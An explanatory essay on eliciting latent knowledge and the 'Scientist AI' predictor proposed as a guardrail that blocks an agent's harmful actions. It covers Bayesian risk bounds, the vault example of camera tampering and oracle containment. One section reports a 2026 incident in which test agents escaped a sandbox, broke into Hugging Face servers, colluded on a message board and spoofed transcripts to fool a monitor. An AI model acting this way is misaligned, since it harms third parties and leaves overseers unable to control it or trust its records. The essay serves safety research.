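# Eliciting latent knowledge from a predictive AI that guards against an agent's harmful actions

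## A predictor that watches over an agent

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The problem becomes pressing when safety depends on the model's answers, as it does in one proposal for controlling AI agents. The proposal is to ask a second system, which only makes predictions, what each of the agent's intended actions would lead to, and to block those it predicts would cause harm. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, who call their predictive system a "Scientist AI".

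An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, such as a program that writes and runs code until a test passes. A predictor only takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, gives the example of a predictor returning 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The statement can also be about what would happen if somebody took a particular action, so a predictor can be used as a guard.

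### One action, from proposal to verdict

The arrangement runs as a loop around everything the agent wants to do.

1. The agent proposes an action and waits. It has no way of carrying the action out by itself.
2. The guardrail, a rule that runs outside the agent, puts a question to the predictor: in this situation, if the action goes ahead, how probable is the harm event? The harm event is an outcome that the designers have fixed beforehand in words.
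3. The predictor returns a number.
4. The guardrail compares the number with a limit that the designers chose. If the risk is low enough, the action goes through. If it is too high, the guardrail stops the action and falls back on something safer, such as doing nothing or asking a human.

This run-time check goes back to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which requires only that harm be defined as an event that either happens or does not. Because words like "harm" are vague, the longer proposal that followed, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), has the predictor consider several plausible readings of a safety rule. An action can then fail the check even if only some of those readings would count its result as a violation. The 2025 proposal also requires the guard to be at least as capable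 as the agent, since a more capable agent could easily get around the check.

The same loop can screen the predictor's own answers. In LawZero's worked example, a user asks how likely it is that certain steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before showing the user this figure, the system estimates how likely it is that releasing it would cause an outcome on the designers' list of harms. That estimate is 30%, which is far too high for a toxin, so the system withholds the prediction.

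The guard is a predictor rather than a second agent with instructions to be careful, because a guard with goals could choose its verdicts to achieve them. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, though it acquires one if its makers artificially give errors on one class twice the weight. On this account, a predictor can model agents in detail and forecast their plans and lies without having a plan of its own. However, if somebody repeatedly asked a predictor what an agent would do next and carried out each answer, the whole system would be an agent.

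### The diamond in the vault

The standard illustration of what can go wrong comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. The report describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI contains a learned predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People rate the predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage would be rated highly.

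Most of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may stop a burglar, while another may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. These outcomes look the same on screen, so the search does not favor the sequence that actually protects the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, is a sensible step, but they doubt it will be enough against a system that can execute very sophisticated plans. They also dislike the idea of an owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system. They would rather ask the model, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

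In ARC's story, the predictor is part of the AI that picks the actions. In a guardrail version, the agent that runs the vault proposes each action sequence to a separate guard. The harm event is that the diamond is no longer on the pedestal once the sequence has finished. Before each sequence runs, the guard's predictor estimates the probability of this event, and the guard blocks the sequence if the estimate is above, say, one in a thousand. The owner no longer has to judge footage or understand the plan, but the diamond's safety now depends on that estimate.

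### Priors, posteriors and things nobody observes

Whether the diamond is really there is a latent variable, meaning a fact about the world that the people asking cannot observe directly. They observe footage, and have to infer the diamond. Bayes' rule says how such an inference should go. Start with a prior, the probability given to each explanation before looking at the evidence. Then multiply it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Rescale the results so that they add up to one, and they are the posterior:

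posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

Evidence changes the posterior only when the competing explanations give it different likelihoods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability of a fake on the vault's pedestal is 1%. The camera shows a diamond. A good fake would produce that picture as reliably as the real diamond, so the posterior stays at 1%, however long anyone watches. Now suppose that a scale under the pedestal reads too light. With the real diamond in place, this would happen once in a thousand times, through a faulty scale, and with a fake it would happen half the time. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0.99 × 0.001 for the real diamond and 0.01 × 0.5 for the fake, so the posterior probability of a fake rises to about 83%.

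A Scientist AI would do this with whole theories of how the world works. Its prior favours simple theories. In Bengio and colleagues' version, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer has a prior 1,024 times smaller. To answer a question, the ideal predictor averages over all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If theories with a combined posterior of 10% imply that a sequence will certainly lose the diamond, and the rest imply that it is harmless, the predictor puts the probability of losing it at 10%. Ordinary training does not protect against overconfidence in this way, because a network can fit the data equally well with a single explanation, which may be the harmless one. Nobody can enumerate all theories, so a real predictor would be a neural network that approximates the average.

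If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", they show only that somebody wrote it. Whether the sentence is true is another latent variable. Its truth is one possible reason it was written, and the author's wish to reassure is another. A model trained only to continue text learns what people would write, including their errors and lies. The Scientist AI is therefore supposed to treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements and give each its own probability.

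None of this guarantees that a model's answers include what the model has worked out. Suppose the vault's predictor correctly forecasts, frame by frame, what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues argue that it must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have foreseen what the camera would display once it stopped showing the room. "Know" can simply mean that the information is somewhere in the model and the model uses it. But the predicted footage shows only a diamond. Information that a model uses in its predictions but need not reveal in its answers is its latent knowledge. An added part, the reporter, has to turn the model's internal state into an answer about the diamond. The reporter may answer with what a person watching the footage would believe instead of what the model itself represents as true.

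A system is honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true, so an honest guard can still be wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents the current form of the proposal, uses "honest" in this sense. The predictor's answers should follow from its prior and its data, regardless of the effects those answers may have, but they may be mistaken because it had too little data or computing power.

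### The break-in at Hugging Face

For years the case for such a guard rested mostly on thought experiments, but in July 2026 a real incident supported it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a "sandbox" without open access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, from 8 July agents used a flaw in an internal package server to get out. They found login credentials that users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No one had asked the agents to do this. They were trying to pass their tests, some of which were probably impossible to pass by the intended route.

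METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out by two of the evaluation organisation's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had improvised, and about 700 that joined the attack. They joined even though they recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended.

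Checking each action before it ran might have worked better. OpenAI sells a coding product with a mode in which another model reviews the riskier commands before they run. OpenAI tried this reviewer on records of the incident and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the agents in those records had never had to get past the reviewer. The reviewer resembles the guardrail described above, but it does not base its decisions on a calibrated probability of a stated harm.

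The agents did try to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts of their work to check for cheating. They looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. According to METR, they managed to make one command appear in the record while a different one ran, and about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small-scale spoofing of this kind. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two accounts do not quite match on how far the tampering reached. Either way, the problem is the same as with the vault's camera, because a guard that judges by the record can be misled by any changes the agent has made to it.

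### From oracles to the Scientist AI

The idea of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, predates all of this work. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how to contain one in a 2012 paper. The worry was that an oracle can affect the world through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which an oracle has unlimited intelligence, has the goal of escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade its keepers to release it.

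They offer two designs that should be safe even so. A low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a short list of answers, none of which could do much damage. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and a machine scores it against what later happens. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if no one saw the prediction. In a small experiment, a network trained in this way learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when the predictions stayed hidden, but not when they became public, because publishing a forecast changed the profit. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was made public.

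A guard's answers also change events, because they determine whether an action happens. The guardrail therefore estimates what would follow *if* the action went ahead. The deeper change since the oracle papers is in how the system is meant to be made safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a system that has dangerous goals and set it up so that those goals do no harm, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop goals in the first place.

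ARC's report of December 2021 came between the two, and shifted attention from an oracle's possible goals to the information its answers leave out. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, even if that only meant understanding clearly why the problem is hard. Bengio's group then took a probabilistic approach. In 2024 they studied whether a system can bound the risk of an action without knowing which theory of the world is correct. Their 2025 proposal built the full Scientist AI around that check and explicitly addressed ELK, which it proposed to solve by separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true". The 2026 paper adds a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions that it states at length. Scientist AI is still a design, and the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that would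 rewrite the training text.

To protect anyone, such a guard must have enough information to predict the harm, and it must report the risk accurately. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would expect given the available data, and they set aside harms from honest mistakes due to lack of data or computing power. If nothing in the data suggests that a vault's camera can be made to replay old footage, an honest guard will let the thief's sequence of actions through. Even a guard with enough information may fail to report the risk. It may have traced the tampering in full and used it to forecast every frame, yet still put the risk to the diamond at close to zero.

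## How the guardrail decides to stop an action

The simplest guardrail stops an action when the predictor's estimate of harm, averaged over its theories of the world, is above a fixed limit. A theory that predicts disaster may barely raise that average if its posterior probability is small, so the guardrail can allow the action even when the data don't rule that theory out.

### Three theories and an average

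Suppose three theories remain plausible after the predictor has processed its data, and they make different predictions about one proposed action. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The products add up to an average of 0.0117. If the limit is 0.05, the action goes ahead, even though it has a 90% chance of ending in disaster under theory C.

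The average, 1.17%, is the right probability of harm to bet with for someone who trusts the posteriors. But the action happens in only one world, where the risk is 0.1%, 2% or 90%, depending on which theory is true. A stricter limit would help, and a limit of 0.01 would stop this action. Even then, the guardrail can allow an action that a theory predicts will certainly cause disaster, if that theory's posterior is below the limit.

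Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The others may outvote that member, but if the committee always defers to whoever predicts the most harm, its estimate of harm can never be lower than the right member's. But real theories are not equally credible, and some far-fetched theory will predict harm from almost any action, so the guardrail has to decide which theories are plausible enough to consider.

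In the example, counting only theories with a posterior above 0.05 leaves A and B. The higher of their two harm estimates is 0.02, so the guardrail still allows the action. Lowering the cut-off to 0.005 adds C, which raises the estimate to 0.9, and the guardrail stops the action. Bengio had put the idea most bluntly in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024): the AI should not take an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. It is difficult to decide how low the cut-off must be.

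### What the 2024 bounds guarantee

Testing a model before release cannot determine whether its next action is safe. Testers cover only the situations they think of, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Bengio therefore argues, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), that the system should calculate an upper bound on the risk of each action. The paper he summarises proves such bounds for two kinds of data.

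The easier case is independent data, where every observation comes from the same unchanging source and doesn't affect the next, as with tosses of a single coin. Here the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. In the example it picks C, which has the largest product at 0.009, so the estimate is 0.9.

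Bengio and colleagues assume that the theories form a list, which may be infinite, that no two of them make identical predictions, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Under these conditions the posterior of the true theory tends to one as data accumulate, so at some point it overtakes every rival for good. From then on, the estimate cannot be lower than the true risk. To see why, write p\* and h\* for the true theory's posterior and probability of harm, and p and h for those of the theory that the guardrail picks. It picked that theory because p × h is at least p\* × h\*. The true theory now has the highest posterior, so p\* is at least p. Therefore

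p\* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p\* × h\*

and dividing by p\* leaves h ≥ h\*.

The weakness in this guarantee is the phrase "at some point", because the proof doesn't specify how many observations are needed before the bound holds. Suppose the true theory still has a posterior of only 0.05 and gives harm a probability of 0.5, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.95 and gives harm a probability of 0.03. Multiplying each posterior by its harm probability gives 0.025 for the true theory and 0.0285 for the false one, so the guardrail picks the false theory, estimates the risk at 0.03 and allows the action. The posterior-weighted average, 0.0535, would have stopped it, so this rule can be less cautious than the one it replaces. The wait may also be long in the cases that matter most, because two theories that disagree only about a rare disaster predict almost the same everyday data, and telling them apart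 takes many observations.

An agent's data are rarely independent anyway, because what it does now affects what it sees next. With dependent data the true theory's posterior need not tend to one, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to collapse. Choose any small probability δ of being wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment:

posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × prior of the true theory

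The proof uses the inverse of this posterior, which does not rise on average with each observation if the true theory generates the data. The paper compares it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a price had more than a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold, someone could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if that happened. So the chance of tenfold growth, and therefore of the posterior ever falling below a tenth of the prior, is at most one in ten.

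Suppose the true theory started with a prior of 0.1 and the designers accept a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. The true theory's posterior should then never drop below 0.01. Theory C has a posterior of exactly 0.01, so it could be the true one, and a guard that ignores theories with posteriors below 0.05 therefore has no guarantee.

To use this result, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a chosen fraction (the cut-off) of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then estimates the risk as the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives. If the cut-off is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never lower than the true risk for any action. With the numbers above, a cut-off of 0.005 meets this condition and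 keeps all three theories, so the guardrail stops the action. A cut-off of 0.05 is too high to meet the condition, and it drops C.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that needs no ranking. It is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Suppose all three theories agreed that an action had a 2% risk. The cruder bound would be 0.018 ÷ 0.01, or 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1, whereas the ranked version gives 2%. However, working out which theories belong in the plausible set, as the ranked version requires, is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

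Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so the designers have to guess the cut-off. The guarantee no longer holds if the cut-off is too high, but setting it too low lets increasingly far-fetched theories block the agent's actions.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payouts. Each of the ten levers in their version has a visible code of ten binary digits, and the machine has a hidden code of the same length. A lever's average payout is the number of positions at which its code and the hidden code both have a 1, and each actual payout varies randomly around that average. All 1,024 possible hidden codes are equally probable at the start, and each pull gives the agent evidence about which one is correct.

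If a payout exceeds a fixed level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The experimenters set this level near the average payout of the best lever on a random machine, so the levers that would earn the agent the most are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every lever.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One used the bound for independent data, another used the bound for dependent data, and a third used the plain average. The fourth used the true hidden code, to show what a perfectly informed guard could achieve. Each guardrail rejected a lever if its estimate of the chance of an explosion was above a limit, which the experimenters varied.

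With a strict limit, the plain average led to no explosions. With looser limits it led to many, and the agent generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail. Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at a limit of 0.1, since a 10% risk taken 25 times ends in an explosion about 93% of the time. The guardrail for dependent data rejected little when its cut-off was close to one, and explosions were frequent. When the cut-off was close to zero, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely blew up and earned little. In between, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The guardrail for independent data was about as strict as the dependent-data guardrail with a low cut-off, although the bandit violates its assumptions.

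These results do not show that the cautious rules make better guards than the average. The rule for dependent data was reliably safer only when it stopped nearly everything, even though the conditions were as favourable as they could be, because the true theory was on the list and a computer could calculate every posterior exactly.

The experimenters also checked how often the estimate for dependent data was at least as high as the true risk. With 1,024 equally probable codes, the theory gives a guarantee only for cut-offs below about 0.001. At larger cut-offs, the estimate was still high enough far more often than guaranteed, but this was because of the less dangerous levers. More worryingly, for levers with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low at large cut-offs.

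### Comparing an action with doing nothing

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule, which bases the guardrail's decision on how much the risk would rise compared with holding back, rather than on how high the risk is. They state the rule for releasing a prediction, but the same comparison can apply to an agent's action.

The rule measures the rise in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

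log-odds(p) = ln( p ÷ (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds about as much as going from 1% to 2%, so a rise in a very small risk is still noticeable on this scale.

The predictor estimates the probability of the harm event twice, once on the assumption that the system releases the prediction and once on the assumption that it abstains. Everything else stays the same, including how the system will treat other questions. The guardrail then withholds the prediction if

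log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If releasing the prediction would lower the risk, the rise counts as zero. The paper gives no value for α, so take α = 1 for illustration.

In the three-theory example, if doing nothing carries a 0.001 risk of harm, the average risk of 0.0117 is a rise of 2.47, so this rule stops the action that the 0.05 limit allowed. If doing nothing carries a 0.01 risk, the rise is only 0.16 and the action goes ahead, even though theory C still gives it a 90% chance of disaster. The rule uses the predictor's averaged probability rather than searching for the worst plausible theory, so a theory that predicts harm stops the action only if it raises the average far enough above the risk of doing nothing.

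The comparison makes sense because some harms may happen whatever the system does. With an absolute limit, a high background risk would stop every action, including harmless ones. But the comparison needs a safe default, an alternative action that is unlikely to cause the harm. Suppose a burglar is already in the vault, and the diamond has a 60% chance of being gone if the agent does nothing. One sequence of actions would lock the doors and reduce the risk to 30%. Another would raise it to 75%. The first passes because it lowers the risk, and with α = 1 the second also passes because it raises the log-odds by only 0.69. An absolute limit of 0.05 would block both and leave the owner with the 60% risk.

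Bengio and colleagues state that their rule assumes withholding is the conservative choice. Where abstaining is itself risky, they say, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a guard for an agent needs a conservative default action or policy. This default can be hard to find and may change from moment to moment. For example, stopping halfway through moving the diamond to another room may be more dangerous than continuing.

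The threshold α applies to one release at a time and does not by itself limit the risk that builds up over many releases. The paper sets a separate threshold for that risk.

### If the true theory is missing

All of the 2024 bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Otherwise, the posterior may never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the predictor considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails to the same degree. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

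Suppose a predictor starts with equal odds on two theories about a coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands tails 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. If heads lead by ten after 100 tosses, the predictor puts the odds that the coin favours heads at about 4,800 to 1. But a fair coin gives one side a lead of at least ten in more than a third of such runs. So a predictor can calculate correctly and still become extremely confident in a wrong theory because the right one was not on its list.

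*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the 2024 paper, argues that this condition takes away much of the guarantee's value. Checking that the list contains a theory that is right about everything relevant to harm would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which the note regards as the safety problem itself. The note also says that if the condition fails, there is no approximate version of the bound to fall back on. This is true of the bound on harm, but Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the posterior would still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that best predict the observed data. Such a theory can predict ordinary footage from the vault almost perfectly and still be wrong about what a new sequence of actions would do to the diamond.

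Bengio responds by suggesting that the list be made as broad as possible, with theories represented as computer programs of any size, so that it includes the correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues likewise require at least one correct model, and argue that language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. Another complaint in the note is that the proofs work only for theories that can be listed. Representing theories as programs answers this too, because all possible programs can be listed.

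But a broad list makes the cut-off much harder to set. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior, a true theory just 100 bits long has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the guarantee needs a cut-off below that. A realistic theory of the world would be far longer. At such low cut-offs, a vast number of strange theories that the data have not ruled out could block an action. Relying on the guarantee would therefore make the guard almost unusable, even though the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as a cautious person can imagine one way a plan could go wrong without first explaining the whole world, but they leave this as an open problem.

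### Working with approximate posteriors

Posteriors can't feasibly be computed exactly for problems much larger than the bandit, so a real guard has to rely on a neural network's estimates. Bengio sees an advantage in this, because more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior even with the same amount of data. On this view, growth in computing power would improve the guard as well as make agents more dangerous.

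Such an estimate may lead the guard to stop a harmless action if the network gives too much weight to an implausible theory. Bengio says the really serious danger is that the network gives too little weight to a plausible theory that predicts disaster, since the guard may then confidently approve the disastrous action. This error is also hard to detect, because theories sampled from the network will almost never include those to which it wrongly assigns a tiny probability.

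He proposes a separate, more exploratory generator to look for neglected theories. He would also have the network consider every published theory. These theories get a favourable prior because a reference to a paper is much shorter than the theory itself. The network should then miss only theories that people have missed too. This is less reassuring for the vault than for a familiar danger, because most of the vault's action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

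In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add a safety margin to allow for error in the guard's estimates. If the estimates stay within 0.01 of the exact posterior probability, a guard with a limit of 0.05 can stop everything it estimates at 0.04 or more. With a limit of 0.001, the same error means that even an estimate of zero gives no assurance, because the exact probability could be as high as 0.01.

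The log-odds rule requires even more accurate estimates. Suppose the risk of doing nothing is 0.001, and an action would raise it to 0.003. The log-odds would rise by 1.1, enough to stop the action if α = 1, but an error of 0.002 in the estimated probability could hide the whole rise. So a margin in plain probability does not carry over to the log-odds rule when the risks are small, and designers would want to keep catastrophic risks small. The paper leaves measuring the size of the errors to future work. Its argument that they shrink also concerns the questions that usually come up, so there could be rare exceptions that an agent might find.

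### Choosing the harm event

Both rules require a harm event chosen in advance. Bengio and colleagues say people should choose it, because the choice depends on values. One of their examples is an AI system reducing people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server. Another is one actor holding more than a stated level of money, computing power or political influence. A third, for a guard on a mental-health chatbot, is severe harm to a given number of users who were healthy at the start.

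Writing such a definition is hard. The paper concedes that a definition of harm that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that its own definition need not be perfect, because nothing in training rewards the predictor for avoiding the event. The definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis of its safety. This limits the damage a poor definition can do to the predictor, but it doesn't help when an agent's plan causes a harm that the definition leaves out.

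The proposals handle vague wording by considering several interpretations. Bengio argues against teaching the predictor from labelled examples of harm, because a model can easily fit the examples without learning the idea behind them. He would instead state the harm in ordinary language, perhaps drawing on a democratic process or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 paper also requires that the predictor not confidently exclude the intended interpretation unless the data rule it out.

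Suppose the agent proposes to move the diamond and its pedestal to a warehouse across town. The harm event is that the diamond is no longer on the pedestal, so under the literal reading the move does no harm. The owner meant that the diamond should stay on its pedestal inside the vault, and the predictor gives that reading a probability of 3%. The average risk is then 0.03, so a limit of 0.05 on average risk would allow the move. A search for the worst reading with a probability above 0.005 would stop it. The log-odds rule would also stop it if doing nothing is safe. With a default risk of 0.001, for example, the log-odds of harm rise by 3.4. Uncertainty about meaning can therefore protect the owner, but how well depends on the rule and the default risk. No rule can protect him against a harm that none of the readings covers, such as an injury to the night watchman.

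The harm event might mean that harm has occurred, or that the system's instruments have recorded harm. This ambiguity is especially awkward because ordinary data cannot resolve it. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in which meaning they use. While the instruments work, both theories predict exactly the same records, so the priors alone determine their relative probability.

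A guard with a low enough cut-off will very probably keep both theories in its plausible set during this time. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the instruments as harmful, the guard can stop the first attempt to tamper. But if an attempt succeeds, the false records enter the data and fit the theory about recorded harm better, so the theory that was right about the diamond loses weight, perhaps sharply.

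## How the Scientist AI predictor is to be trained

A guardrail needs probabilities that approximate the posterior, but ordinary language-model training teaches a network to continue text as people would. Bengio and colleagues plan to change both the text and what the training rewards. Software first rewrites each source as a record of who claimed what. A network then learns to assign probabilities to statements about the world, including the recorded claims. The training may not depend in any way on the effects of the network's answers.

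### A sentence from a brochure

Suppose the company that made the vault's camera printed this sentence in a 2025 brochure: "This camera can only show live footage." If it is true, nobody can hide a theft by making the camera replay an old recording. A model that took the sentence as fact would assign that trick zero probability.

Contextualisation, the first step, sorts every record into factual observations and communication acts. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven results. Everything else is a communication act, recorded with its source, place of publication and date. The brochure's sentence therefore becomes "The manufacturer's brochure stated in 2025: this camera can only show live footage." This record is true even if the claim about the camera is false.

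Attribution also turns text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", into a claim that can be, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" Moral claims in the dataset are attributed too, so its designers need not decide whether such claims can be true. If they can, Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the predictor would find the right answers.

The second step adds a latent variable for whether the camera really can only show live footage. Bengio and colleagues require this step whenever a communication act makes a claim. The added statement has no attribution, like a factual observation, but the dataset does not list it as true. It is a hypothesis whose probability the predictor has to estimate.

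Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor starts by giving the manufacturer's claim a probability of 50%. The manufacturer would print the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and, because it sells cameras, with probability 0.6 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the brochure raises the claim's probability only to 60%. The dataset also contains a 2026 report by a security researcher, who writes that she made the camera replay an hour-old recording. Such a report has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is false and 0.01 if it is true, so the claim's probability falls to about 7%.

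Nobody can give the network 7% as the correct answer, because nobody has calculated the real posterior. The network has to learn from how well the latent statements explain the records. If it assigns near certainty to the claim that the camera can only show live footage, the researcher's report becomes hard to explain, and training should lower that probability. Training on the observed text alone would not correct it, because the claim is unobserved. Bengio and colleagues require that the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, be zero only when every answer equals the posterior, but they don't give a formula for the loss.

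### The Explainer

Now the agent proposes a sequence of commands, and somebody asks the predictor whether it would make the camera replay old footage. The predictor can answer directly, in one pass through the network. It can also use the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes latent statements relevant to the question. Here the Explainer proposes the claim about the camera, and the predictor decides how often to count it as true. In 100 samples it would do so about 7 times. If the commands never work when the claim is true and work half the time when it is false, the average over the samples is about

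0.07 × 0 + 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.465

or 47%. The system can show the latent statements along with this figure, so a person can check what it depends on. Bengio and colleagues compare such statements to the sketch of a proof. A mathematician may be unsure about a conjecture at first sight and much more confident after judging each step of a sketched proof.

If the posterior probabilities were exact, the average would be the same whichever latent statements the Explainer proposed. The choice matters because a real network's answers aren't perfectly consistent with each other. Breaking a hard question into easier ones can improve the result, but the Explainer can also distort it by picking statements that mislead the predictor.

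Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, call the two parts a generator and an estimator, and argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. They say a misleading argument from the generator does little damage if the estimator scores it fairly. That seems right for a false step, which the estimator can mark down. A relevant fact the generator omits is a bigger problem, because the estimator must already have taken it into account.

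The 2025 proposal divided the work between a world model, which generated theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which used those theories to answer questions. In the 2026 design, the world model is largely implicit in the predictor, and the Explainer puts the parts relevant to a question into words.

### "Is it true?" and "what would people say?"

In the example, the claim about the camera has a 7% chance of being true. The chance that the manufacturer's next brochure will repeat it is 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.93 × 0.6, or about 62%. A model trained to continue brochures learns only the second probability. The contextualised predictor is supposed to learn both, and to distinguish them by whether the question attributes the claim to a source.

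Attribution alone does not tell the predictor how much weight to give a source. Suppose 20 online shops copy the manufacturer's sentence. They would have copied it whether or not it was true, so the probability should stay at 7%. If the predictor treated each copy as a new brochure, it would multiply the odds by 1.5 twenty times and become 99.6% sure that the claim was true. Fornasiere and colleagues say that flooding the internet with "the Earth is flat" would only improve a contextualised model's understanding of the people who say so. This holds only if the model learns how claims spread, which the names and dates in the records help it do.

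Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions to separate what is true from what people say. The first, factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10), is that with enough data, the most probable theories will explain what people say largely through facts about the world. Facts cause beliefs, and beliefs cause statements, so a single fact about the camera can explain the researcher's report, a customer's complaint and a change in the next model, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Facts also constrain one another more than statements do. An accurate record can show one person saying that the camera can replay footage and another saying that it can't, even though only one of them can be right.

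The second assumption, adequate natural-language semantics (Assumption 4.11), is that enough data and computing power will produce a predictor that does not rule out the intended meaning of a statement, as the guardrail requires. The predictor has to connect the unattributed sentence to the actual camera rather than to, say, the security industry's opinion of it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to happen because the same words must fit varied evidence, including paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and measurements. A deviant meaning might fit some of this evidence, but fitting all of it would need a longer and therefore less probable explanation.

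This argument is good where measurements are plentiful. If a laboratory has pointed the camera at a clock and logged the time on the screen, predictions based on the industry's opinion will sometimes contradict the log. The argument is much weaker for a method of tampering that nobody has tried. In that case, what well-informed people believe may explain the available text about as well as the truth does, and the predictor needs to model people's beliefs anyway to explain what they write.

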